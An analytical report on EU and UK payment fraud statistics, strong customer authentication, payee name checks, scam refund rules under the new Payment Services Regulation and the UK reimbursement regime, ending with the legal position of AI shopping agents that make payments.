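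PSPs reported €2.5 billion of fraudulent transfers and €2.2 billion of losses, the amount that victims, PSPs and others were left to bear. Two secondary accounts confuse these figures. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025) puts transfer fraud at €2.2 billion, while the trade publication Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn as scams overtake security controls* (2025) calls the €2.5 billion "losses". The EBA's press release probably added to the confusion because it gives the loss figure for transfers but not the value of the fraud. PSPs report a loss for the period when they book it, which may not be the period of the fraud. This could explain why card losses in 2024, at €1.33 billion, were slightly higher than card fraud itself.

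Early figures for 2025 continue the trend. In the second half of the year, the value of fraud in the euro area rose 8% from a year earlier to €1.9 billion, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026). Transfer fraud rose by about 15%, while card fraud fell slightly. In Belgium, transfer fraud rose from about €216 million in 2024 to €307 million in 2025, according to WAM's *Value of fraudulent transactions rises by 35% to €369 million in 2025* (2026).

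### Fraud with and without SCA

In 2024, payment service providers used strong customer authentication for 77% of electronic transfers by value and about 71% by number. For card payments, the shares were 64% by value and 40% by number. The card share by number is low mainly because people pay contactless in shops.

In 2024, card payments within the EEA without SCA had twice the fraud rate of those with it, by both value and number. When the payee's PSP was outside the EEA, the rate without SCA was three times as high by value and four times as high by number. For transfers, by contrast, fraud rates were higher with SCA. The EBA and ECB chart the rates behind these comparisons but don't print the numbers. They do print the fraud rates of remote card payments without SCA, sorted by the reason for skipping it.

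| Why the PSP did not require SCA | Fraud rate by value, second half of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Low value | 0.11% |
| Payee on the payer's trusted list | 0.02% |
| Recurring payment of the same amount | 0.13% |
| Secure corporate system | 0.02% |
| Low risk, according to the PSP's analysis | 0.08% |
| Merchant-initiated transaction | 0.12% |
| Other | 0.16% |

The last row shows that PSPs classed about a quarter of remote card payments without SCA as outside the rule for "other" reasons. The EBA and ECB doubt that all of those payments fell outside it.

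French figures for merchant-initiated transactions are worse than the European ones. Fraud made up 0.314% of their value in 2024 and 0.222% in 2025, compared with 0.155% and 0.124% for internet card payments. The law accepts one approval with no maximum amount for merchant-initiated transactions. The rates alone don't show whether merchants charged too much or thieves used stolen card details with merchants who didn't ask for SCA.

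### Why safe payments distort the comparison

A PSP requires SCA for payments it suspects and exempts those it thinks are safe, which makes SCA look less effective than it is.

Suppose a payment service provider handles €100 million of online card payments and its risk software sorts them into two equal groups. SCA would prevent 80% of the fraud in either group.

| Group | Fraud if nobody had to authenticate | What the PSP does | Remaining fraud | Fraud rate |
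|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious, €50 million | €200,000 | Requires SCA | €40,000 | 0.08% |
| Safe, €50 million | €20,000 | Exempts them | €20,000 | 0.04% |

SCA has cut fraud from €220,000 to €60,000, yet payments with SCA have twice the fraud rate of payments without it. If the payment service provider had instead required SCA for a random half of all payments, the fraud rate would have been 0.044% in that half and 0.22% in the other, which shows that SCA's true effect is to reduce the fraud rate by a factor of five.

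Now suppose the risk software is worse at identifying safe payments, and the "safe" group has €80,000 of fraud instead of €20,000. Its fraud rate is then 0.16%, so payments without SCA have twice the fraud rate of payments with it, rather than half, even though SCA still prevents 80% of the fraud.

More generally, let r be the fraud rate that the challenged payments would have without SCA, s the rate of the exempted payments, and e the share of fraud that SCA prevents. The statistics then give the ratio

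s / (r × (1 − e))

while the true effect is 1 / (1 − e). The two are equal only if s = r, which means that the PSP's choice had nothing to do with risk.

The first case resembles transfers, where the EBA and ECB explain the higher fraud rate with SCA in much the same way. Their explanation is credible because two of the most common exemptions for transfers cover companies' own secure payment systems and transfers between a customer's own accounts. The fraud rate on the first was only about 0.0001%, and a thief gains little from the second. But the rate on transfers to payees on a trusted list was about 0.004%, compared with 0.001% for all transfers. It isn't clear why, though some thieves may have got their own accounts onto such lists.

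Card payments resemble the second case. Their fraud rate was twice as high without SCA, even though selection works against SCA, which suggests that the true effect is larger. Payments in shops also lower this ratio, because the comparison covers all electronic card payments. Shop payments had a fraud rate by value of 0.007% in 2024, compared with 0.091% for remote card payments, and many contactless payments count as payments without SCA. For remote card payments alone, the EBA's earlier figures showed that the fraud rate by number of payments was five times as high without SCA.

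Fraud under the low-risk exemption also suggests that SCA reduces fraud. PSPs had picked these payments because they looked safe, so if SCA did little, they should have had far less fraud than the rest. Their fraud rate was 0.08%, only a little below the average for all remote card payments. That average includes purchases outside the EEA, which are much riskier, so the exempted payments would probably compare less well within the EEA.

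### When thieves move to other payments

Other biases make SCA look more effective than it is. A thief who can't get past it may look for payments that don't require it. The EBA and ECB suspect that thieves do this, because most types of remote card payment without SCA have higher fraud rates than card payments overall.

Suppose thieves steal €100,000 from each of two equal groups of payments, and the PSP then requires SCA for the first group. Half of the theft there moves to the second group, so thieves now steal €50,000 from the first and €150,000 from the second. The fraud rate is three times as high without SCA, but the total stolen is still €200,000. We can't distinguish this shift from a real reduction by comparing payments made at the same time. We have to compare total fraud before and after the change.

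Fraud rates can also rise when a security measure works. France restricted card payments by phone and post, where the customer gives the card details to the merchant. In 2025 the value of these payments fell by 21%, while the value of fraud on them fell by 7%. The fraud rate therefore rose from 0.271% to 0.322%, even though less money was stolen.

### Seventeen times as much fraud outside the EEA

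In the December 2025 results, card fraud was about 17 times as high when the payee's side was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require SCA, as when it was inside. The EBA cites this difference as evidence that SCA works.

But the comparison is with *domestic* payments. It leaves out payments from one EEA country to another, for which the rule is the same. The EBA and ECB give enough other figures for a rough estimate of the fraud rate on these. Out of every €100 of card fraud in 2024, about €30 was on domestic payments, €40 on payments to other EEA countries and €30 on payments outside the EEA. The fraud rate for all payments abroad was a little over seven times the domestic rate. If the domestic fraud rate is 1, the amounts that people spent are in these proportions:

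- domestic: 30 / 1 = 30
- outside the EEA: 30 / 17 ≈ 1.8
- all payments abroad: 70 / 7 = 10
- other EEA countries: 10 − 1.8 = 8.2

The fraud rate for payments to other EEA countries is then about five times the domestic rate (40 / 8.2), even though SCA is mandatory on both sides. The rate for payments leaving the EEA is about 3.5 times the rate for payments to other EEA countries.

Even that smaller factor isn't all due to SCA. Card payments outside the EEA had substantially higher fraud rates even when the payer had passed SCA. The EBA and ECB also suggest that PSPs in different countries cooperate too little against criminals, and they credit the chips on payment cards with limiting the use of counterfeits. The mix of purchases probably matters too, since people presumably buy from distant countries mostly online, and the fraud rate by value is 13 times higher for online card payments than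 for those in shops.

The figure has also changed over time. In August 2024 the ECB reported a factor of ten for the first half of 2023. The SCA requirement hadn't changed in the meantime, so the increase to 17 must have other causes, possibly including revised data.

### France before, during and after the rollout

French national figures from the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement avoid some of these problems because they go back to 2015, before SCA. They cover all uses of cards, including purchases in shops and cash withdrawals. The rates here are the Observatoire's fraud figures divided by its totals.

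| Year | Value of card transactions | Value of fraud | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | €592 billion | €436 million | 0.074% |
| 2016 | €628 billion | €426 million | 0.068% |
| 2017 | €665 billion | €387 million | 0.058% |
| 2018 | €704 billion | €439 million | 0.062% |
| 2019 | €736 billion | €470 million | 0.064% |
| 2020 | €694 billion | €473 million | 0.068% |
| 2021 | €784 billion | €464 million | 0.059% |
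| 2022 | €879 billion | €464 million | 0.053% |
| 2023 | €942 billion | €496 million | 0.053% |
| 2024 | €977 billion | €519 million | 0.053% |
| 2025 | €1,005 billion | €475 million | 0.047% |

The rate fell in 2021 and 2022, just after French issuers had begun to refuse online payments that didn't comply with the rule. That timing is consistent with SCA reducing fraud, but the rate had fallen by about as much between 2015 and 2017, before anyone had to use SCA. Starting from 2020 also makes the later fall look larger, because the pandemic had pushed purchases online, where fraud is higher.

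The fraud rate for internet card payments is more useful, since the shift from shops to the internet doesn't raise it automatically. It halved between 2020 and 2025 to 0.124%, which puts the 2020 rate at about 0.25%. Roughly three quarters of the fall had happened by 2024.

The last quarter came in 2025 alone, four years after the rollout. The Observatoire attributes the recent improvement partly to its plan for remote card payments that don't go through 3-D Secure. The plan targets the riskiest channels and the merchants with the most fraud, and limits how much a card can be used within a short time. Part of the plan closes ways around SCA, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of SCA. A timeline in Beau and Lasalle (2026), *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel*, shows the introduction of SCA, this plan and a programme against manipulation of the payer as separate pieces of work within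 the same ten years.

The new rules also brought defences such as fraud monitoring and the extra purchase data in the newer version of 3-D Secure. A simple comparison of fraud in France before and after the rollout therefore measures the combined effect of all these changes, not the effect of SCA alone.

France is also atypical. In 2024 it had the highest card fraud rates in the EEA, at 0.057% by value and 0.034% by number, so it may have had more to gain from SCA than a country like Poland, where the rate by value was 0.013%.

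The French figures for transfers are less encouraging. Fraud on transfers that customers order through online banking rose from about 0.004% of value in 2024 to 0.006% in 2025, although SCA was normally required in both years.

Staggered enforcement makes better tests possible. In early 2021 French issuers began refusing non-compliant payments above €500 about a month before they began refusing those above €250. Someone with monthly fraud figures by amount could compare payments of €600 with payments of €300 during that month. The pandemic and better monitoring would have affected both groups similarly, so a fall in fraud on the larger payments alone would be good evidence for SCA. The United Kingdom began enforcement more than a year after the EU's deadline, so it could be compared with EU countries in a similar way. The EBA and ECB's series can't be used for either test, because it starts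 in 2022 and has only half-yearly totals.

Even without such a test, SCA probably reduced online card fraud in Europe substantially. Payments with SCA had less fraud even though PSPs had applied it to the riskier ones, and French internet fraud fell when the rule came into force. The size of the reduction is much less certain. For transfers, the figures are consistent with either a large or a small benefit. Many banks required a code for each transfer long before 2018, so the rule may have changed less for transfers.

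### No figure for dynamic linking alone

None of these figures separates the effect of dynamic linking from that of two-factor authentication. The law requires both for remote payments, so the figures for remote payments with SCA combine the two. In shops, SCA applies without dynamic linking, but a thief there usually needs the card itself, so comparing shop and remote fraud can't show what linking adds. The EBA and ECB describe what a linked code must cover but don't estimate how much fraud it prevents.

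The European figures break down fraud by method, and one category, "modification of a payment order by the fraudster", resembles the browser malware that first led banks to link codes to payments. It accounts for only 1% to 2% of transfer fraud by value, or between €25 million and €50 million in 2024.

Such a small share could mean that dynamic linking works very well, or that thieves now find it easier to deceive the payer than to write malware and would do so with or without linked codes. There is no comparable figure from before the rule. PSPs may have classified some malware cases as orders issued by the thief. Some of the modified payments may well have had valid codes, if malware changed the order before the payer approved it.

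Banks have data that could show more about what dynamic linking prevents. Each time a bank refuses a code because the amount or payee has changed, it could record the refusal and investigate the cause. The number of attacks among these refusals would be a minimum for what dynamic linking prevents, because it would leave out thieves who no longer try. The bank would have to exclude harmless cases, such as a shop adding a delivery charge after the customer had approved the price.

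Before European rules required dynamic linking, the British banks Barclays and NatWest used similar card readers, but only Barclays' codes covered both the amount and the full account number. Comparing malware fraud at the two banks would have helped show whether this difference reduced fraud, though the banks also had different customers and transaction limits.

An experiment to measure the effect of dynamic linking would give customers the same two factors and the same display, but link the code to the payment for only a random half of them. EU law rules this out for remote payments, but it doesn't require dynamic linking when a customer changes her registered phone number or adds a trusted payee. A bank could link the approval to the new number or account for a random half of its customers and compare how much fraud follows in each group. If it also randomly assigned some customers a separate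 device to read the details on, it could measure the effect of linking separately from that of the trusted display.

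## Payers deceived into approving, and the checks and refunds added since

Manipulation of the payer makes up more than half of transfer fraud by value, according to the EBA and ECB's figures for 2024. Fraud in which a thief modifies the payment order makes up at most 2%. When the payer is manipulated, the display, the code and the payment usually all match, and the fraudster has deceived the payer about something else.

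Manipulation's share of transfer fraud rose sharply from 2023 to 2024, according to Payment Expert. One consultant put it at about 70% in a webinar summarised by The Paypers (2026), but the summary doesn't give a source for the figure.

SCA may have helped drive thieves from stealing codes to deceiving payers, but it can't by itself explain the sharp rise in 2024, because banks had required it for most transfers well before 2023. The EBA comes close to attributing the shift to SCA. It considers SCA effective against the frauds that were common when PSD2 came into force, and says that criminals now manipulate genuine users into authenticating or target exempted payments.

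Faster payments probably contributed. According to the same consultant, about 30% of EU transfers by number were instant in 2025. A victim who realises her mistake ten minutes after an instant transfer is too late to stop the payment. The Paypers' *Staying ahead of modern payment fraud*, an industry article, reports that fraud recalls are ten times as common for instant payments as for ordinary transfers.

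### Three ways to deceive a payer

Some fraudsters give the payer a false reason to pay. A caller claims to work for her bank and tells her to move €8,000 to a "safe" account before thieves empty hers. In other cases, a man she met online says he needs money for an operation, or a website promises 12% a month on an investment. She may know exactly whose account she is paying into, and every detail of the payment order can be true, because the lie is about what will happen to the money.

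**The payer can be wrong about who owns the account.** The payer receives the e-mail about the bookshop's new bank details and sends €120 to a thief. She has a good reason to pay and has chosen the right shop, but the account number is wrong. The account holder's name alone could expose the fraud.

A fraudster can trick a payer into approving the enrolment of his device. He phones and says he needs a code to cancel a suspicious purchase, but the code registers his phone with the payer's bank or adds the payer's card to his mobile wallet. For each payment he then makes, his phone shows the correct amount and payee and generates a valid code. PSD2's dynamic linking duty doesn't cover enrolment.

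Refund rules treat enrolment differently from the other two deceptions. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) defines an authorised push payment scam as a consumer authorising a payment while being wrong about the recipient or the purpose. After a fraudulent enrolment, the thief orders the payments, so they are unauthorised. PSPs presumably also report them as orders issued by the fraudster, so the manipulation figures would leave out some payers who were tricked into giving an approval.

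### Who bears the loss

Users bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost to transfer fraud in 2024, or roughly €1.9 billion. The EBA attributes this mainly to scams. The users' share was 38% for card payments and 26% for e-money.

The gap reflects PSD2's refund rules, which protect a payer who did not authorise the payment. Her PSP normally has to refund her if a thief uses her card details, but if she sends €8,000 to the "safe" account herself, it will usually argue that she authorised the payment.

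Yet manipulation alone doesn't seem to explain the 85%. Suppose it caused 60% of transfer losses and the victims bore all of that. To reach 85%, users must also have borne 25 of the remaining 40 percentage points, or

25 / 40 ≈ 63%

of the losses from other transfer fraud. Most of that is payments ordered by thieves, which PSPs should refund unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Even if manipulation caused 70% of the losses, users bore half of the rest. The estimate is rough, since the published share refers to the value of fraud and not to losses. But it suggests that PSPs often blame the payer for an unauthorised payment, or classify a disputed one as authorised.

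Card fraud figures also show that a right to a refund may not be worth much in practice. The EBA and ECB report that users bore as little as 12% of card fraud losses in some countries and more than 87% in others, although PSD2 applies in all of them. In Ireland, users bore €84 million of the €112.7 million lost to payment fraud in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

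### What an account number leaves out

A payer can't tell from an account number who owns the account, and until recently most European banks didn't check whether the name the payer typed matched the account holder's. If the payer entered a thief's IBAN, dynamic linking only prevented that IBAN from being changed.

Verification of payee closes part of this gap. Since 9 October 2025 PSPs in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before the payer approves a euro transfer. The check works as follows:

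1. The payer enters the bookshop's name and an IBAN.
2. Her PSP sends both to the PSP that holds the account.
3. That PSP compares the name with the account holder's and returns an answer within seconds.
4. The payer sees the result and decides whether to go ahead.

There are four possible answers. The examples below assume that she has typed "Harbour Books".

| Answer | What the payee's PSP finds | What the payer learns |
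|---|---|---|
| Match | The holder is Harbour Books | The name fits the number |
| Close match | The holder is Harbor Books Ltd | The holder's actual name, so that she can compare |
| No match | The holder is a private person | The money may go to somebody else |
| Verification not possible | It can't complete the check | Nothing about the holder |

None of these answers blocks the payment, according to The Paypers' *Verification of Payee readiness by country* (2026). But a customer who ignores a warning and pays the wrong account may lose the right to a refund.

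Businesses can switch off the check of names against IBANs for bulk files. Nobody has to read the list of payees, so a false IBAN among 2,000 salaries can pass without a person or a computer comparing it with a name.

The check also depends on the name the payer types. If the thief's e-mail says the bookshop now uses an account in the name of its accountant, Maria Keller, and the account belongs to a Maria Keller, the payer types that name and gets a match. Thieves can arrange this through a money mule, someone who knowingly or unknowingly lets them use a genuine account. The Paypers' industry article describes the check as highly effective against honest mistakes but less effective against sophisticated fraud, partly because mule accounts can pass it.

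A warning may not help when the payer believes a scammer's story. A caller posing as her bank can tell her to expect a name mismatch because the supposedly safe account is in a colleague's name. He is on the phone while she reads the warning, usually without anyone from the real bank there to contradict him.

### Results of the name check

After a year, 2,724 of the 2,806 PSPs in the European register answered name checks. Another 137 euro-area PSPs in the ordinary transfer scheme were missing from the register, including central banks, building societies and consumer-credit banks. The Paypers draws no legal conclusion from their absence. The register doesn't show how often names match or what payers do after a mismatch.

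Latvia's central bank runs a checking service that handled 57.4 million requests between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* (2026). In a survey, 68% of the population had noticed a name check, and half of those, or about a third of the population, said such checks had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. Attempted fraud can hardly be that common, so most of these cases were probably typing errors or outdated details. Preventing them is useful, but the survey doesn't show how much money the checks keep from thieves.

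Australia started a similar service in July 2025. Australian Payments Plus' *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026) reports that the service had made more than 100 million checks by March 2026, and that customers of one bank had abandoned over 450,000 payments after a "no match". At least some people therefore react to the warning, but the number of abandoned payments doesn't show how many frauds were prevented, since a customer may correct the name and try again.

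False alarms could weaken that reaction over time. About 20 in every million European transfers are fraudulent. Suppose that all 20 produced a "no match", and that 1% of honest transfers did too because of nicknames, trading names and spelling. Payers would see about 10,020 warnings, and only about one in 500 would concern a fraud. Someone who has seen several harmless warnings may reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too. The true rate for honest transfers is unknown, so figures on match rates would be very useful.

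European fraud statistics can't settle the matter yet. The latest figures end in December 2025, only twelve weeks after the check became mandatory.

### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU's broader response is the Payment Services Regulation, which will replace most of PSD2's rules on how payments work. The Commission proposed it in June 2023, and negotiators from Parliament and Council agreed on a text in November 2025. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors approved that text on 22 April 2026. The Council adopted its position on 29 October.

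Parliament's economic affairs committee then voted 45 to two to recommend approval, according to The Paypers (2026). The full Parliament had not yet voted at the start of December, when Dnews' *Μετρητά χωρίς ΑΤΜ και επιστροφή χρημάτων στα θύματα τραπεζικής απάτης* (2026), a Greek news report, described the final stage of the reform. The indicative date for that vote was 14 December. Parliament can reject or amend the Council's position only with an absolute majority of its members, so adoption is likely.

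Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force. If the Official Journal publishes it between mid-January and the end of March 2027, they will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029. The name check will extend to all credit transfers six months later.

**Monitoring.** The technical standards already require PSPs to watch for signs of fraud. The new regulation makes real-time monitoring compulsory for the payee's PSP as well as the payer's, and covers data about the device and the banking session. Monitoring the payee's side helps detect mule accounts. For example, a student's account that normally receives €900 a month might take in €8,000 from each of five strangers in an afternoon and send it all abroad. The student's bank would see all five transfers, while each victim's bank would see only one unusual payment.

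PSPs will also have to join arrangements for sharing information about fraud. They must have objectively justified grounds for suspicion before exchanging the specified data, and Legal 500 adds that a PSP must assess shared information before relying on it in decisions about a customer relationship. Without that assessment, one bank's mistaken suspicion could lead several others to close a customer's accounts.

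**Refusing and freezing payments.** The payee's PSP will have to freeze any transaction it finds suspicious, according to *Payment services deal*, the European Parliament's press release on the 2025 agreement. PSPs will also have to offer customers spending limits and ways to block payments. A limit of €1,000 a day would have kept most of the €8,000 in the payer's account while they had time to think or talk to someone, though it would not have exposed the false story about the safe account.

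The press release also says that a PSP must refuse an order if the payee's name and account number don't match. This would be a major change, because payers can currently continue after a warning. Legal 500 and The Paypers describe the extended name check without mentioning a duty to refuse, so it is unclear how strict the final rule is. At the false-alarm rate assumed above, automatic refusal would stop 10,000 legitimate transfers in every million.

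**Refunds for impersonation fraud.** Under the best-known change, a PSP must refund a consumer in full if a fraudster impersonating that PSP tricks her into making a payment. According to Legal 500, the fraudster must have used a communication channel attributed to the PSP, such as its phone number, and the consumer must promptly report the fraud to the PSP and the police. She loses the right to a refund if the PSP proves that she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The PSP has 15 business days to refund her or justify a refusal, according to Dnews.

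This departs from PSD2, since a valid approval no longer settles who bears the loss. However, the refund right depends on whom the fraudster pretends to be. The payer can get her €8,000 back if the caller claims to be from her bank, but not if he tells the same story while claiming to be a police officer. The Paypers also lists investment and romance scams among those without a refund right.

Parliament's 2024 version would have extended the refund to impersonation of other public and private bodies, but the Council did not propose this, according to Hogan Lovells' *PSD3 Coreper approves Council of EU's amended PSD3 and PSR texts*. Limiting the refund to bank impersonation has some logic, because a bank can act against callers who display its phone number, for example by letting customers check in the app whether the bank is calling. It has no comparable influence over people who impersonate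 the police, though its software can monitor the payment in both cases.

PSPs can recover the cost of some refunds from other companies. The payee's PSP must compensate the payer's PSP if its failure to apply the name check caused the payment to go wrong. Hosting services may have to pay if they ignored notices about fraudulent content. Telecom companies have to combat false caller IDs but face no compensation claims under the regulation.

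Parliament's press release also says that a payment counts as unauthorised if a fraudster initiates or *changes* it, and that the payment service provider is then liable for the full amount. If malware changes an order before the payer approves it, the payer's authentication code is valid for the altered order, but on this description the payer would not be responsible for the payment. The provider would bear the loss when the payer is shown a false order, which gives it a reason to invest in a trusted display.

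### Changes to authentication

The regulation changes SCA much less than it changes liability. Besides the clearer treatment of merchant-initiated transactions, Arthur Cox mentions more precise rules on when SCA applies and new accessibility requirements. Legal 500's overview of the main measures lists no change to dynamic linking. The EBA has to draft new technical standards within 12 months of publication, so details such as the content of the code could still change.

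The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the text agreed in April 2026, changes the rules for firms outside banking whose technology carries out the authentication. Under recital 17, a technical service provider that provides and verifies the elements of SCA needs an outsourcing agreement with the PSP. This could apply to the provider of a device wallet that checks the payer's fingerprint. A technical service provider that fails to support SCA is liable for direct financial damage, up to the amount of the transaction.

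The accompanying directive also describes the order of events more carefully than PSD2 did. In recital 13a of the Council of the European Union's *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026), somebody places a payment order, and the PSP checks whether the payment "has been authorised and authenticated" before executing it. Listing authorisation and authentication separately improves on the recital in the old technical standards, which inferred the payer's consent from her identity. But the PSP still can't observe consent directly. It has a code, a record of what it displayed, and whatever its monitoring reveals about the circumstances.

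### Mandatory refunds in the United Kingdom

Since October 2024, the United Kingdom's Payment Systems Regulator has required PSPs to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and small charities that fraudsters deceive into making a domestic bank transfer. The payer's PSP and the payee's PSP each pay half. The British rule is broader than the coming EU rule because it applies equally whether the fraudster poses as a bank employee, a police officer or a romantic partner.

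PSPs don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim, a cap the regulator lowered from £415,000 after industry objections, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. They can also deduct up to £100. Refunds generally don't cover payments to crypto exchanges, transfers between a person's own accounts, or disputes about goods that arrive late or broken. A consumer can also lose her refund if she took too little care, for instance by ignoring relevant warnings.

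| What happened to the payer | EU, under the new regulation | United Kingdom, since October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| She paid a caller posing as her bank | Full refund, under conditions | Refund up to £85,000, under conditions |
| She paid a caller posing as the police | No specific refund right | Same |
| She fell for an investment or romance scam | No specific refund right | Same, unless she paid through a crypto exchange |
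| She paid a false invoice | Compensation if a PSP applied the name check wrongly | Same as for other scams |
| A thief enrolled his own phone and paid | Rules on unauthorised payments | Rules on unauthorised payments |

The regulator commissioned an evaluation from the consultancy Frontier Economics, which found that the average monthly value of these scams was 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of fraudulent payments fell from about 40,000 a month to 35,000. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%.

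Other published refund rates are higher because they leave out scams that the rule doesn't cover. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that PSPs returned £316 million, or 88% of the money in eligible claims, between October 2024 and March 2026. Consumers made about 438,300 claims in that period, of which 301,500 were eligible, so the 88% figure excludes almost a third of claims. Rates ranged from 21% to 94% across PSPs, though Frontier warns that part of this difference comes from how they recorded claims.

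The costs look reasonable so far. Frontier estimates that PSPs spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and administration. Subtracting this from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. This calculation excludes refunds, because they only move a loss from the victim to the PSPs. Total refunds hardly changed, since PSPs reimbursed a larger share of a smaller amount of fraud.

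It is hard to tell whether the refund rule caused the fall in fraud, because every PSP came under it at the same time and Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison. Its best evidence is that fraud fell most at the PSPs that had the most before, and so had the most room to improve. This suggests the rule had an effect, but firms with unusually bad figures in one year often have better ones later without any change in policy. Interviews add some support, as PSPs said the rule was an important reason for stronger controls, though they also mentioned existing plans and the growth of scams.

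UK Finance, which represents British banks, objects that the evaluation undercounts scams that victims notice late. Victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what has happened. UK Finance's own figures, which count claims when PSPs close them, show an increase in 2025. Frontier attributes the difference largely to investment scams that began before the rule, and says its data agree with UK Finance's once it counts claims the same way and leaves out investment scams. This is plausible, but the comparison then excludes one of the types of scam in dispute. The 21% figure is best read as applying to scams that victims discover within about a year.

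### Whether refunds make payers careless

Refunds may make payers less careful. Suppose a transfer of £1,000 has a 5% chance of being a scam. Without refunds, the payer's expected loss is £50. If she expects to get 88% back, it is £6, and she may no longer bother to make a phone call to check the story. Fraudsters could also tell victims that the bank will refund them if anything goes wrong. And some people may invent a scam with a friend who receives the money, which the industry calls first-party fraud.

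The British figures give little support to this so far. PSPs rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and about 2% in the first quarter of 2026. Frontier found no evidence that changes in consumer behaviour had affected the level of reported fraud. People also have reasons to be careful even if they expect a refund, because losing money to a scam is distressing, takes time to sort out, and may still cost them £100.

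But the rejection rate is a poor measure of how careful customers are, because it also depends on how strictly PSPs judge them, and a PSP may rather refund £200 than argue about it. The regulator claims only that it sees no evidence of *significant* moral hazard (taking more risk when somebody else pays), according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026).

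The first year was also a weak test of whether refunds make people careless. Only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and the average share of losses that victims bore fell only moderately, from 46% before the rule to 35% after it. If awareness and refund rates both rise, behaviour may change in ways that the present data can't show. The number of low-value scams rose in spring and summer 2025, which could mean that people had become less careful with small sums or that thieves had moved to payments that attract less attention.

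Even if refunds make payers somewhat less careful, PSPs may become careful enough to make up for it. A payer on the phone to a skilled liar will struggle to detect the fraud, and the experiments with changed account numbers found that many people check little even when nobody is pressing them. The payer's PSP can compare the transfer with millions of others, and the payee's PSP knows how long the account has been open. In the UK, incentives changed most clearly for payees' PSPs, which previously had little reason to worry about money arriving from another bank's deceived customers. The EU regulation obliges the payee's PSP to monitor incoming payments but doesn't make it share the cost of every refund, so supervisors will have to enforce much of what British PSPs now have a financial reason to do.

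The British rules may change again. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult formally on its scam policies in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

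## AI agents start to pay, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 companies began to offer AI agents that pay for what they find. *AI Powered Payment Agents*, a briefing by the law firm Ashurst, lists Amazon's "Buy for Me" and Google's "Shop with AI Mode" among the early examples. The EU has no special regime for such agents. PSD2 and the technical standards apply as they stand, according to *Agentic Payments* (2026), an article by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

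How well the law fits depends mostly on whether the payer is available to approve the purchase once the shop and price are known. Suppose she wants to buy running shoes for less than €100. Her agent can find a pair and ask her to approve a payment of €94 to a particular shop. Or she can set the €100 limit, go on holiday and let the agent buy a pair when a price falls.

### The payer approves the final purchase

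If the customer is present, little changes. The agent searches and fills in the checkout page, and the issuer asks her to authenticate. Her bank's app shows €94 and the shop's name, she gives her fingerprint, and the code covers that amount and that payee. Article 5 applies regardless of who filled the basket. The bank's app is also a trusted display that the agent does not control, so if the agent told her the shoes cost €49, she can see that they cost €94.

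This protection fails if the agent can complete the authentication itself. An agent that operates her phone may be able to read a texted code or type in a password it has seen before. The bank then receives a valid code for €94, but she never saw the amount. PSD2 requires payers to take all reasonable steps to keep their security credentials safe, and PSPs to keep those credentials from everyone but the payer. Ashurst says bank contracts usually forbid customers to share their credentials. The firm suggests that agents should receive card details only as a token, a substitute number with limited use.

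An agent's provider may need a licence if the agent makes bank transfers, because placing an order at the payer's bank on her behalf is a regulated service. Taylor Wessing thinks a company does not need a licence if it supplies only the technology, never holds customers' money and leaves the payment to a licensed PSP. In its view, a firm without a licence or a licensed partner can hardly offer a complete payment agent in the EU.

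### The payer sets limits and leaves

When the payer only sets a limit, the shop and the price haven't been chosen yet. If she approves "running shoes for less than €100" on Monday, that approval can't produce the code that Article 5 requires for a €96 payment two weeks later to a shop she has never heard of. Unless she comes back to approve the payment, it needs an exemption or must fall outside the SCA requirement.

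Her consent is easier to arrange because she can give it in advance, but she and her PSP must agree on its form. Ashurst warns that an agreement with the shop or the agent's provider may therefore not be enough for a card payment. She would also need terms from her card issuer that recognise what the agent does.

The law firms differ on who is liable if the agent misunderstands her. Taylor Wessing considers a purchase generally unauthorised if it doesn't meet all her criteria, so her bank would have to refund it. Ashurst finds it unclear who is liable when an agent exceeds or misreads its instructions. The difference matters when instructions are vague. If the agent buys trail shoes, she may say they aren't running shoes, and her bank has no way to tell whether they match what she asked for.

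Several legal routes could let the agent pay while she is away.

| Route | What she does before she leaves | Running shoes from any shop for less than €100? |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted payee | Adds a shop to her bank's list, with SCA | No, only from listed shops |
| Low-value exemption | Nothing | No, unless they cost €30 or less |
| Low-risk exemption | Nothing | Yes, if the PSP's fraud rate is low enough and nothing looks unusual |
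| Recurring payment | Authenticates for a series | No, amount and payee have to stay the same |
| Merchant-initiated transaction | Gives a shop permission to charge her card, with SCA | No, only from shops with her permission |
| Blocked amount | Approves €100 to one shop | No, only from that shop |

The trusted list suits an agent that reorders from a few regular shops. But the law sets no maximum for payments to a listed shop, so the €100 limit exists only in the agent's instructions. If the agent orders ten pairs, her bank may skip SCA for that order too.

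The low-risk exemption is the only one that lets the agent shop anywhere. But an agent may well look unusual to the PSP, for example if it orders at three in the morning from a data centre in another country. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) notes that agents can make many payment requests within seconds, a pattern that fraud software usually treats as a sign of a compromised account. The firm suggests giving the software more information, such as the payer's original instruction and a token that identifies the agent. Until PSPs do this, they will probably refuse agents the exemption fairly often. Even then, the payer can't count on it, because the PSP decides case by case.

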